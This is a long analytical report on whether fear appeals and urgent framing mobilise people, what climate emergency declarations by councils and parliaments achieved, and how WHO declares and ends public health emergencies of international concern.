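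Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24, close to the overall figure, but the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.45. More than half of all the samples consisted of university students. Campaigners who use the results therefore have to assume that messages about legislation work much like messages about flossing or condoms.

The main reason for doubt is response efficacy, or how much an action reduces the threat. A vaccine might cut a person's risk of a disease by 90%, whatever her neighbours do. Suppose that 100 emails would raise the chance of a moratorium on the bacterium from 30% to 70%, and that a moratorium would halve the risk to the woods. The average email would then raise the chance of a moratorium by 0.4 percentage points and lower the expected risk to the woods by 0.2% of its level without a moratorium. The resident would also benefit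 from a moratorium if other people wrote and she did not.

Her email may still be worth sending, because it takes five minutes and protects the woods for 10,000 people. But campaigners can't honestly tell her that the outcome depends on her, as they nearly could with a vaccine. They have to persuade her that enough other people will write, that the council will listen and that the moratorium will work. A frightening description of the bacterium doesn't support these beliefs about groups and institutions.

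A test of 17 messages with more than 30,000 US residents suggests that such beliefs matter. The most effective message, described in Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *How to motivate collective action on climate* (2026), gave examples of past campaigns that had changed public policy, showed a video of climate marches and invited people to recall or imagine making friends through activism. It increased willingness to take public awareness actions, such as sharing a video or committing to attend a demonstration, by 30%, and political actions, such as signing a petition or writing to a representative, by nearly 14%.

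Because the message combined several elements, it is unclear how much of the increase came from the evidence of success and how much from the prospect of making friends. Some of the actions were also commitments that people might not keep. Madalina Vlasceanu, the study's senior author, says that people in her earlier work on personal actions such as recycling mainly chose what was easy, whereas for collective action they wanted to do "the thing that will work". If she is right, making a political request easier will not be enough to persuade people who think it pointless.

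### Sharing a warning and working for a cause

Alarm can increase one kind of action and reduce another. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, meant to arouse negative emotions. A control group read a literary passage. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs and support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media.

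The last task required real effort. Participants searched pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for each page completed, up to eight.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, but it reduced the number of trees people earned. It also lowered support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, although it made even sceptics more willing to share.

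This looks like Witte's two responses, with frightened people passing on the warning and then giving up, but the length of the interventions could also explain it. Those that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people who had already spent several minutes on a survey may have wanted to finish. One of them asked participants to write a letter to a child who would read it in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change. It raised policy support the most of the 11 interventions and seems unlikely to cause despair, yet it also reduced tree planting.

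The time people spent on the messages probably doesn't fully explain the negative effects on tree planting. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five interventions increased tree planting, but some of the negative effects remained. The adjustment was exploratory, and people who spend longer on a message may differ in other ways from those who hurry. Over half of the control group completed all eight pages of the tree-planting task, so the interventions had more room to lower the average than to raise it.

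Neither measure directly captures mobilisation. Participants only said whether they intended to share, and the task tested patience with numbers more than willingness to influence a decision. Still, the experiment suggests that shares are a poor guide to effort. A frightening post about the bacterium could spread quickly through the town without bringing more people to the council meeting.

### Dire endings and cliff edges

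People may also withdraw because a warning conflicts with their beliefs about the world. Many people believe, to varying degrees, that the world is just and orderly and that people mostly get what they deserve. A prediction that climate change will ruin the lives of innocent children conflicts with this belief. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued that some people resolve the conflict by doubting the prediction.

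Two experiments tested how belief in a just world affects people's responses to dire warnings about global warming. In the first, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *global warming warnings can backfire*, students answered questions about their belief in a just world and then read a news article about global warming. Half of the articles ended with dire warnings and the rest with possible solutions. In the second, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" or "Often, justice will not prevail", which temporarily strengthened or weakened their belief in a just world. Among people with a strong belief in a just world, dire messages increased scepticism when they offered no solution and reduced it when they did.

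The second experiment had only 45 people in two groups, so it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least about 0.85 standard deviations, nearly three times the average for fear appeals. Studies this small usually overestimate the effects they find. Feinberg, Willer and two colleagues later published a replication, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), which describes psychologists as still disagreeing about whether dire and solvable messages interact. In the far larger 63-country experiment, the gloomy message did not lower belief in climate change on average, although that experiment did not measure belief in a just world. The 2011 result is a reason to include a solution in a warning, but it is weak evidence that dire warnings turn people into sceptics.

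People can also accept a danger completely and conclude that nothing will stop it, which researchers call *doomism*. In *Navigating the climate change minefield*, Johnstone and Stickles (2024) suspected that certain metaphors encourage it. A cliff edge divides the future into safety and disaster, whereas in a minefield each step adds to the danger, so it is always worth stopping. They recruited 1,542 Americans who believed in climate change and analysed the answers of the 1,201 who passed their checks. Participants read a paragraph that used one of the metaphors or neither. Some versions mentioned human actors ("we are driving the earth towards it") and others did not.

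The cliff-edge metaphor did not make people more fatalistic. The predicted share who thought the country was unlikely to avoid catastrophic climate change was 66% in the control group, 59% in the cliff-edge group and 58% in the minefield group. Only the minefield group differed clearly from the control group, and the two metaphor groups did not differ significantly from each other. Perceived urgency was the same in all three groups, but 96% of people already rated it high, so a metaphor could hardly have raised it.

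Johnstone and Stickles conclude that the metaphors help only when the text also shows people acting. The share of pessimists was 56% when the text included human actors and 60% when it did not, and only the 56% differed significantly from the control group. But with roughly 480 people in each of these groups, the 4-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the two versions may have worked equally well. No version changed how much people thought their own actions could help, which about half of them rated low. The researchers point out that a low rating may be accurate, because no one person can do much about the climate.

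### Anger and hope

People can fear a danger whatever caused it, but anger usually requires someone to blame. If residents learn that the company knew its bacterium was spreading and hid the results, they may be angry even if they never visit the woods, and they know whom to complain about. The same would be true of people who blame AI companies for harm that has already happened. Witte's model leaves out this political use of anger because it doesn't include judgements about who is responsible.

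Yet angry people need a plausible target and something to demand of it. In the test of 17 messages, those that relied on guilt or anger were less effective on average than the best ones. The anger messages were about the climate, where responsibility is spread across billions of people and many governments. The result may not apply to a dispute with one company, and anger people already feel may affect them differently from anger that a survey arouses in a few minutes.

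Hope is similar to efficacy but not the same. A resident may hope for a moratorium because she thinks the campaign can win, which gives her a reason to join. Or she may hope the company's scientists will solve the problem, and see no need to act. A message that reports progress can encourage either kind of hope, which may be one reason why studies of hope disagree, as studies of fear do. Climate Outreach's *hope fear and the extinction rebellion* expresses doubt that the debate has a clear-cut answer if people must choose between hope and fear. A warning can describe both a frightening danger and a campaign with a good chance of success in the same paragraph, as the second leaflet did.

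### What a deadline adds, and what happens when it passes

A deadline gives people a reason not to wait. Without one, the resident can keep putting off writing to her councillor. If the council votes on Tuesday, an email on Wednesday is useless. A date also helps people act together, because sixty emails in one week are more noticeable than sixty spread over a year. But if the leaflet arrives an hour before the vote, she mostly learns that she has missed her chance.

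A campaign can set a deadline for an action, such as a council vote on Tuesday, or for the danger itself, such as a warning that nobody will be able to recall a bacterium after the spring planting. If the vote doesn't go their way, campaigners can name another one. The second kind of deadline is harder to replace, because the campaign has already told people that action after that date will be useless.

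Suppose that the planting takes place and the council has done nothing. One resident visits the woods in June, finds them green, decides that the campaigners were wrong about the danger and stops writing. Another still believes every word of the leaflet, but he stops writing too because he concludes that the woods are lost and no longer believes a response would help. A third learns that a recall in the autumn could still save half of the woods, and she carries on.

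A campaigner who only counts emails can't tell the first two residents apart, but they need different replies. The first needs to know why the damage takes years to appear, but that explanation would only deepen the second resident's despair. The second needs evidence that later action still prevents some of the harm. If the campaigners simply announce a new date, they may help the second resident but confirm the first resident's suspicion. Repeated false alarms may also leave people tired of warnings.

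The second resident's attitude seems common on climate change. Johnstone and Stickles cite a survey in which more Americans believed that humans cannot deal with global warming than denied that it is happening. In their own experiment, people who thought the problem urgent were also more likely to think the country would fail to avoid its worst effects. Neither result shows that missed deadlines cause this pessimism.

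*When social movements fail or succeed* describes an experiment in Santiago in which researchers invented an environmental organisation that campaigned against air pollution. They had a random half of the participants take part in a collective action, and led people to see the movement as a success or a failure. A similar study could compare responses to different setbacks by telling some people that the campaign had missed a final deadline and others that it had lost one vote of several. It could then ask everyone about the danger and invite them to help again.

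In the meantime, it is safest to give a true deadline and also say what happens if it is missed. The campaigners could say that a recall before planting would save nearly all of the woods, and that more would be lost with each month of delay after that. This is less dramatic than a single date, but it gives people a reason to act now and would still give them one in June.

### Telling people to act or inviting them

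Most of these experiments took place inside surveys. But Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement that demands emergency action on the climate, let researchers test messages on people going about their ordinary lives. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that the trial reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. Each user saw one version of an advertisement for a local Extinction Rebellion talk in the week before it took place.

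The versions combined two tones with three kinds of picture, showing flooding, a protest or a diverse group of people. Some versions told people to act, using the movement's usual phrase "don't stand by idly", and others politely invited them. Users could click to register their interest in the talk.

The urgent instruction did better than the polite invitation in all three cities, and it did best with the picture of flooding. Yet people in earlier focus groups had said they preferred polite requests, which gives campaigners a good reason not to rely on what supporters say they like. In *Tell, don't ask* (2026), Ganga Shreedhar, who led the study, attributes the result to how well the tone fits the situation. A polite suggestion seems out of place beside a picture of a flood, and people may then doubt that the problem is urgent.

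The result fits Witte's model, since every advertisement made the same small, manageable request. For the same reason, it doesn't test the model's prediction about withdrawal. It also provides little evidence about the word "emergency", because it concerns an instruction and a picture. Shreedhar told LSE that asking nicely "backfires", which overstates the result. The invitation attracted less interest than the instruction, but the trial provides no evidence that it put people off the talk.

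Engagement was highest in Birmingham and lowest in Cardiff, even though Cardiff faces a higher risk of flooding. Shreedhar suggests that actual risk matters only if people know about it and connect it with climate change. People aged 45 and over were more likely to click, perhaps because of who uses Facebook.

The researchers could not measure attendance, so the trial does not show that the clicks led anyone to a talk. The advertisement with more clicks could even bring in fewer people. For example, if 100 people click on the instruction and 5% of them turn up, while 70 click on the invitation and 10% turn up, the talk gains five people from the instruction and seven from the invitation. An urgent tone might equally attract more committed people, which would widen its lead. Extinction Rebellion could find out which version brings more people by giving each its own registration code and checking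 the codes at the door.

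## What climate emergency declarations achieved

More than 2,300 governments, nearly all of them local, have declared a climate emergency since 2016. Their declarations are typically symbolic, but many councils set early dates for reaching net zero and wrote plans to meet them. Far fewer set money aside, and there is very little evidence that declaring an emergency reduced emissions.

### From a book to a parliamentary motion

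The campaign for declarations began in Australia. David Spratt and Philip Sutton argued in *Climate Code Red* (2008) that governments should declare a state of emergency to break with business as usual. *Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments' Declarations of Climate Emergency* (Ruiz-Campillo, Castán Broto and Westman, 2021) describes how a network of Australian climate groups then took up the phrase.

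In May 2016 the campaign site Climate Emergency Declaration launched a petition to Australian parliaments and councils. Besides a declaration, the petitioners called for zero emissions, the removal of excess carbon dioxide from the air, and resources on the scale needed. They pointed to how quickly countries had restructured their economies in wartime. They also asked every government that declared an emergency to encourage others to do the same.

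Darebin, a municipality in Melbourne, made the first climate emergency declaration on 5 December 2016. Hardly any other governments followed in the next two years, according to Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues' running total.

| Date | Local governments that had declared |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | 1 |
| December 2017 | 3 |
| December 2018 | 26 |
| June 2019 | 368 |
| December 2019 | 919 |
| April 2020 | 1,000 |

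Almost nine in ten of the first thousand declarations came in 2019. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, had published a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. The report didn't use the phrase "climate emergency", but Extinction Rebellion often cited it. The movement wanted governments to "tell the truth", set up citizens' assemblies and reach net zero emissions by 2025, according to IEMA, a professional body for environmental managers. School strikers were protesting at the same time. Howarth and colleagues interviewed 16 British academics, policymakers and campaigners for *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?* One academic recalled that the huge demonstrations of March and April 2019 "broke into the public consciousness", and that governments then started to declare emergencies.

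Scotland's First Minister declared a climate emergency on 28 April 2019, and Wales followed the next day. On 1 May the House of Commons unanimously approved a non-binding motion to declare one, proposed by Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition. Parliaments in Ireland, Canada and France declared emergencies within months, as did the European Parliament in November. Campaigners had asked for a mobilisation on the scale of a war, but the type of declaration that spread fastest was one that legislatures could approve without opposition.

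### How many governments have declared

The campaign Climate Emergency Declaration now counts 2,366 jurisdictions in 40 countries that have declared a climate emergency, including 18 national governments and the European Union. Growth has slowed a great deal. In December 2020 the campaign had already counted 1,854, nearly four fifths of today's total.

The total is approximate. The campaign relies heavily on English-language media, so it probably misses declarations elsewhere, and, as Quartz points out, governments share no definition of a climate emergency. The campaign says it counts only binding motions and therefore excludes the House of Commons motion, yet its list of national declarations includes the House of Commons. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues counted 84 local declarations in Canada in April 2020, whereas the campaign now counts 635. Some of the difference may come from new declarations,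 but the two counts may also include different kinds of resolution.

The campaign doesn't explain how it treats the few declarations that have been repealed. Reform UK, which had promised to "scrap net zero", won majorities in ten English councils in May 2025, and three of them, Durham, Kent and Staffordshire, passed motions that year rescinding their declarations. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues had repeated the geographer Mike Hulme's observation that it is hard to see how anyone could undeclare a climate emergency. DeSmog's *How Will Reform Rule Affect Local Climate Policy?* (2026) named the same three councils.

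### A new vocabulary in the newspapers

In May 2019 the *Guardian* changed its style guide to prefer "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" over "climate change". Its editor-in-chief, Katharine Viner, said the older phrase sounded "rather passive and gentle" for what scientists were describing. News organisations in Spain, India, Poland and the Czech Republic made similar changes.

*From "Climate Change" to "Climate Crisis"?*, by Schäfer, Hase and colleagues, measured how often 16 newspapers in eight countries used urgent terms such as "climate crisis" or "climate catastrophe" in 89,887 climate articles published between 1996 and 2021. Before 2019, 2.47% of articles used at least one such term. The share rose to 12.47% in 2019 and 17.09% in 2021.

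These figures are probably too low, because the search found only articles that used "climate change", "global warming" or "greenhouse effect" at least twice. It missed articles that used "climate emergency" throughout instead. Over the whole period, "climate crisis" appeared in 2.54% of articles, compared with 0.73% for "climate emergency".

The effect of the declarations is hard to separate from that of the protests and the *Guardian*'s decision, because all three came within a few months. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that local declarations may explain why newspapers in New Zealand used "climate emergency" in 2.23% of articles, compared with 0.58% in Britain. But Britain had 445 local declarations by April 2020 and New Zealand had 12, fewer even relative to population. If declarations explained the difference, British newspapers should have used the phrase more, especially as the *Guardian*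 was one of the two British papers sampled.

Editors changed their language, but this did not necessarily change their readers' minds. In the experiments on terminology, the word "emergency" did not, on average, make people more worried or more willing to act.

### What 300 local governments promised

Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues read 300 local declarations from 24 countries and recorded the reasons each government gave and what it intended to do. A third cited international policy, such as the Paris Agreement. About a quarter cited their own record on the environment, 22% mentioned pressure from citizens and environmental groups, and 14% were following other cities. Only 9% mentioned damage climate change had already done locally, and 15% gave no reason. Officials in the German town of Villingen-Schwenningen suggested that a declaration "would not hurt".

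Practical commitments were uncommon.

| Commitment in the declaration | Share of the 300 |
|---|---|
| Make or revise plans, such as a climate or transport plan | 19% |
| Set a specific target for the city | 9% |
| Assess the climate impact of policies or developments | 9% |
| Create a committee or other body | 8% |
| Restrict future council decisions | 7% |
| Find or request money | 3% |
| Move away from fossil fuels | 2% |

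Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues conclude that most cities did not adopt plans that went much further than their existing ones. They also found no council using the declaration to justify authoritarian measures, which some scholars had feared.

The 300 declarations in the sample are better evidence of promises than of results. Resolutions typically require officials to prepare a plan and report back within three to six months, so a declaration that mentions no money may still lead to spending later. The sample also overrepresents countries with fewer than 25 declarations, which supplied about half of the texts but only around 15% of all local declarations at the time. Britain had 44% of the total but a much smaller share of the sample, and British councils seem to have been unusually willing to name dates.

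### London's targets and the means to meet them

Between January 2019 and January 2020, 28 of London's 32 boroughs declared a climate emergency. According to Howarth and colleagues' records, 26 of the 28 set a date for net zero emissions, and 22 of them chose 2030, twenty years ahead of the national target.

Some councils chose these dates more by copying others than by analysis. The motions were so similar that the councils may have worked from a template, and a campaigner described "a bit of a copycat thing" and doubted that much thought had gone into the timelines. Several boroughs also competed to be the greenest. Copying made it easy for the idea to spread, but a neighbour's choice of date is no evidence that a borough can meet it.

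Many boroughs could not keep the promise in their declarations alone. British councils have few powers over how people heat their homes or travel, and an interviewee from a policy organisation said that without more powers, direction and money from national government, the promise "just simply can't be delivered". Most motions ended by asking the government for all three. Councils have more control over preparations for floods and heat, yet only three of the 28 declarations mentioned adapting to climate change.

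Some interviewees thought the declarations had brought scattered local efforts together. One said that nearly every borough was doing more than before, including boroughs that had avoided the word "emergency". If boroughs without a declaration were also doing more, something besides declarations was prompting all of them to act.

Party politics largely determined which boroughs declared a climate emergency. All 24 boroughs controlled by Labour or the Liberal Democrats did so, compared with four of the eight controlled by the Conservatives. Bromley, one of the four that refused, argued that action mattered more than words and set a net zero target of 2029, a year earlier than the targets of most boroughs that declared.

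### Kent from declaration to repeal

Kent County Council, in south-east England, declared a climate emergency in 2019. CIBSE Journal's *Reform councils challenge net zero policies* reports that the declaration set an ambition to reach net zero by 2050. The council chose 2030 for its own operations and wrote a Net Zero Plan.

Kent's plan seems to have stalled at the budget stage. After Reform UK took control in May 2025, the council announced that dropping its net zero targets would save £40 million over four years, by cancelling renewable energy projects on council buildings and the switch to electric vehicles. However, de Quay and Sethi (2026) report in *The Reform UK party's approach to climate change and net zero* that these were potential projects with no funding allocated, so cancelling them was not a saving in the ordinary sense. This also suggests that, six years after declaring an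 emergency, Kent had identified and costed projects but had not committed money to them.

In September 2025 Reform councillors proposed a motion to rescind the declaration, and the council passed it by a large majority. In the motion, the councillors complained that the council had had "no discernible effect on the world's climate" since 2019, and that the declaration had influenced purchasing in ways that harmed small local suppliers. If the second complaint is true, the declaration changed how the council spent money, though its opponents had reason to exaggerate the harm.

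The council then replaced its Net Zero Plan with an Energy Efficiency Plan, but it still reports its emissions as one of its main performance measures, so this routine practice outlasted the public promise that preceded it. Something similar may have happened in Durham, where signed contracts, rather than the declaration, protected energy schemes when the new leadership looked for savings among those "not currently contractually committed".

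Declarations and targets can come apart in either direction, as four English councils show.

| Council | Declaration | Emissions target |
|---|---|---|
| Bromley | Never made | Net zero by 2029 |
| Derbyshire | Never made | Net zero by 2032, now in doubt |
| Lancashire | Kept | Scrapped |
| Kent | Rescinded | Scrapped, but emissions reporting continues |

Lancashire's councillors asked their cabinet to end voluntary emissions reporting, although the declaration remained in place. Anyone relying on the list of declarations to see which councils were still acting would be wrong about both Lancashire and Bromley.

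Darebin is a more encouraging case. It was the first council in the world to declare a climate emergency and one of the first to write a climate emergency plan. Darebin City Council's *Darebin's climate action* credits the measures in that plan with a 71% cut in the council's own emissions. In July 2024 councillors unanimously adopted a second plan, which runs to 2030. The political commitment had by then lasted eight years, so it was more than a gesture. But the 71% is the council's own figure and covers only its operations, not its residents' homes, cars and businesses. It also doesn't show how much Darebin would have cut without a declaration. A council keen enough to declare first would probably have cut its emissions anyway, though perhaps by less.

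### Comparing places that declared with places that did not

Greener places declare climate emergencies more readily, so larger emissions cuts there may not result from declaring. Carbon Copy's *Where Ambition Leads To More Action* reports that British local authorities with more ambitious climate targets and plans had also been more effective in cutting carbon dioxide emissions, based on government figures up to 2019. Most British councils declared between December 2018 and October 2019, so their declarations, and the plans that followed, had almost no time to affect these figures. Most of the difference probably has other causes, and a later study could find a similar one even if declaring had no effect.

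A council's politics, its money and local public opinion probably all affect its climate action. In *Party politics and the effectiveness of local climate change policy frameworks*, Clegg (2023) found that English councils with Green councillors tended to have stronger climate plans. Climate Emergency UK's *Councils with higher spending power do better on climate action* (2026) reports that an extra £200 of spending power per resident went with a 0.8% better score for climate action. A council's score was also 1.9 percentage points higher for each extra point of local public support. All three factors probably also make a council more likely to declare an emergency.

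Adjusting for these differences is difficult. If Green councillors get stronger plans mainly by persuading their colleagues to declare an emergency and then holding them to it, comparing only councils with equal numbers of Greens would remove part of the declaration's real effect along with the bias.

The comparison most favourable to declarations comes from Victoria, Australia. *Implications of declaration of climate emergency on Australian local government policy* (2025) used a large language model to search more than 90 council policy documents for "climate emergency mode", a set of features that researchers expect of an emergency response. Councils that had declared an emergency showed more of these features, and the study concludes that declarations influence policy and are more than symbolic.

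That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. Climate Emergency Declaration's *Beyond the words*, a summary of research on the same state, reports that 39 of Victoria's 79 councils had declared by the end of 2022, and that 38 of those belonged to regional climate alliances, which help councils design their climate policies. Because only one council outside an alliance had declared, it is nearly impossible to separate the effect of declaring from the effect of membership. The measure is also biased towards councils that declared, since a council that has announced an emergency will write its later policies in those terms, whether or not it spends more or emits less.

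Other favourable studies have no comparison group. Climate Emergency Declaration's *Australia* presents a study of 30 Victorian councils as showing that declarations lead to a stronger response, but all 30 councils had declared an emergency. The Climate Mobilization, an American campaign group, found that places that declared brought their targets forward from 2050 to 2040, 2035 or earlier and improved their monitoring, but places that made no declaration may also have brought their targets forward in those years.

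*Does declaring a climate emergency impact consumer behavior?* (Maennig and Rohde, 2025) dealt with the problem more carefully. It followed new electric car registrations in German districts from 2015 to 2023 and used *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares how much each group changed instead of where each ended up. Suppose electric cars rise from 4% to 20% of sales in districts that declare an emergency, and from 2% to 18% in districts that don't. The districts that declared finish two points ahead, but the estimated effect is zero because the share rose by 16 points in both groups.

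Maennig and Rohde found no significant difference between districts with and without declarations. Their method accounts for any lasting advantage of greener districts, but it assumes that sales in both groups would otherwise have risen by the same amount. If demand was already growing faster in greener districts, the method would make declarations look more effective than they were, so this bias can't explain the lack of a significant difference. If one town's declaration also influenced buyers in neighbouring districts, the method could make declarations look less effective than they were.

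The result is evidence against the idea that declaring an emergency inspires people to buy greener cars. It is much weaker evidence about council policy, because the price of an electric car depends mainly on manufacturers and national governments, and a council could cut its own emissions substantially without affecting car sales.

Climate Emergency Declaration cites an estimate that British declarations and the plans that followed will prevent about 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. This forecast could be right only if councils carry out their plans and would not have made the same cuts anyway, and the evidence leaves both in doubt.

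Close votes might provide a better test. In 2019 councillors in Barnet, Bexley and Havering rejected motions or proposals to declare an emergency. If researchers could find enough councils where a motion passed or failed by one or two votes, they could compare the two groups' budgets and emissions five years later. The groups would probably be similar in other respects. Party discipline may make such close votes rare, so the study might have to include several countries.

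### Commitments to enforce or support already there

Campaigners hoped that a declaration would give them a promise they could enforce. Howarth and colleagues heard some support for this from one campaigner, who suspected that some boroughs had refused to declare because a declaration "could hold them to doing something about it". Over half of the boroughs that declared appear to have kept involving citizens afterwards, through assemblies or in other ways, which gave residents regular chances to ask about progress.

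Campaigners can enforce councils' net zero promises only through embarrassment and elections, because English councils have no statutory net zero targets and no duty to report their emissions. An environmental law charity found that many councils lacked clear milestones and monitoring (*Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric*, Local Government Lawyer). If a council promises net zero by 2030 but sets no target for 2025, residents will struggle to prove that it is behind schedule until it is too late to catch up. The MJ, a local government magazine, reported that 84 British councils, about a fifth, had published no climate plan.

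Elections can also work against campaigners, as they did in Kent. Seven of the ten councils that Reform UK won in 2025 dropped their emissions targets. The leaders of Derbyshire and Staffordshire still said they would meet their legal obligations on emissions, and North Northamptonshire replaced its 2030 target with the national date of 2050. De Quay and Sethi take this as a sign of how much local progress depends on the national Climate Change Act, which, unlike a council's declaration, a new council majority can't rescind.

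Declarations may simply have recorded support that already existed, and the evidence for this is strong. Left-leaning and greener councils were more likely to declare, and many cited their environmental record as the reason. British areas with more ambitious climate plans were also cutting emissions more effectively before a declaration could have made much difference.

Some critics argue that declarations replace action. Hurlbert (2021), in *Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene*, gives the example of Ireland, which declared an emergency in 2019 while a procedural rule about public spending held up its Climate Emergency Measures Bill. She also cites research linking universities' declarations to their competition for students. These cases show that an institution can declare an emergency while delaying action or promoting itself, but not that it would have acted faster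 without the declaration. In the available comparisons, places that declared generally did at least as much as others, so declarations are unlikely to have greatly reduced action. However, greener places are more likely to declare, which could hide a small reduction.

The two readings are compatible. Councils that already wanted to act were the most likely to declare, and declaring may then have given them a target date, a plan and public attention that they would otherwise have gained later or not at all. London's 2030 targets are the best evidence for this because so many boroughs adopted them within a year, although Bromley set its target without declaring an emergency. There is reasonable evidence that new plans followed declarations, but it can't separate the effect of declaring from the effect of the politics behind it. There is little sign of new funding. The evidence for lower emissions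 is mostly councils' own figures and comparisons in which greener places would have done better anyway.

*Crisis as catalyst?* proposes judging declarations by their diffuse effects on how city governments work, instead of by direct policy progress. This is reasonable if a declaration mainly changes who attends meetings or which questions officials ask. But such effects should eventually appear in budgets and emissions, and residents have little reason to care about them if they never do. Climate Emergency UK's average score for councils' climate action rose from 32% in 2023 to 38% in 2025. At that pace it would reach only about 53% in 2030, the deadline most London boroughs set for net zero.

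## What a legal declaration of emergency sets in motion

A legal declaration of emergency, unlike a council's climate emergency resolution, activates powers, duties or funds, but who receives them varies. When the World Health Organization (WHO) declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), most of the new duties fall on WHO, and governments can ignore its advice. When a US President declares a national emergency, the President's own administration gains powers, which it can use to speed up construction as easily as to stop something dangerous.

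### How WHO declares an emergency

The procedure comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, according to WHO's *Emergencies* (2019). It starts in the country where something unusual happens. Officials there have 48 hours to assess the event by answering four questions, which WHO's *Reporting events* lists:

- Could the event do serious harm to public health?
- Is it out of the ordinary?
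- Is there a serious chance that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a serious chance that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification.

According to PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas, WHO then verifies the report, assesses the risk and considers convening an emergency committee. The committee consists of outside experts, at least one of whom should be nominated by an affected country. It advises on whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), what countries should do about it and when the emergency is over. The Director-General makes the final decision on all three.

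A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths, so WHO can declare a PHEIC based on how an outbreak might develop.

On 15 May 2026, according to WHO Africa, a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Two days later WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) applies the PHEIC criteria one by one. Congo had only eight confirmed cases but 246 suspected ones, and eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger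 outbreak than anyone had detected. No approved vaccine or treatment existed. Two travellers had already carried the virus to Uganda, and controlling it would require several countries to coordinate. WHO acknowledged significant uncertainty about how many people had the virus and where, so the declaration rested partly on a precautionary argument, as some climate scientists' emergency claims do.

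Tedros was the first Director-General to declare a public health emergency of international concern before convening a committee, according to WHO (2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

After a declaration, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, and in this case he did so on 22 May. They are advice, and WHO cannot penalise a country for ignoring them. They expire after three months unless he extends them. Under the amended rules in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the declaration also allows WHO to share information that countries gave it in confidence, and obliges it to work to remove barriers to vaccines and other health products. Countries undertake to help each other, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources".

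The Director-General ends a PHEIC when the event no longer meets the definition, after seeking the committee's views. An affected country can propose ending it. Declarations have no expiry date, and the 2014 polio declaration was still in force when Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025) reviewed 101 committee statements in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* The three researchers urged the committees to communicate more clearly and transparently.

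### A higher level of alarm

In June 2024 governments amended the Regulations to add a "pandemic emergency", a level above the ordinary PHEIC. The change took effect in September 2025. A PHEIC qualifies only if a communicable disease causes it. The disease must be spreading widely to and within several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action involving the whole of government and society. A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions, so WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before health systems are overwhelmed.

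WHO had not declared a pandemic emergency by early December 2026. The Ebola epidemic was the most obvious candidate. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in Congo by 17 November. The next day, Tedros kept the outbreak's status as a PHEIC. It probably failed the first condition, because Uganda had ended its outbreak by September, and Kenya and Nigeria, which had imported cases, were counting down to declaring theirs over.

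The new level adds little legal force, because almost every duty in the amended Regulations applies to any PHEIC, "including a pandemic emergency". Moving an outbreak to the higher level mainly sends a stronger signal. The separate Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, could change this. If it comes into force, it would reserve some vaccines for WHO to distribute in a pandemic emergency. In early 2026, allAfrica reported that governments were still negotiating an annex that they had to adopt before countries could sign the agreement.

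### What followed six declarations

WHO declared eight PHEICs between 2009 and 2024. Five of them, together with the 2026 Ebola declaration, drew quite different complaints.

| Outbreak | Declared | Ended | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | WHO exaggerated the danger |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | WHO declared too late |
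| Covid-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | Governments were slow to respond |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | African countries got no vaccine |
| Mpox | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | Vaccines and money came too slowly |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Still in force | Donors were slow to pay |

Critics of WHO's response to H1N1 objected to its June 2009 pandemic announcement as well as its declaration of a public health emergency of international concern. The announcement was based on a six-phase scale that measured the virus's spread, not its severity, and it activated vaccine contracts that some governments had signed in advance. The disease turned out milder than officials had feared. France had ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about six million people. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the waste of public money and the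 unjustified fear, and journalists revealed that drug companies had paid some of WHO's advisers. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions.

Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers later estimated that the virus killed roughly 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year. The charge of exaggeration therefore applies more to the vaccine orders than to the original declaration, which WHO made when reports from Mexico suggested the disease was much deadlier than it turned out to be.

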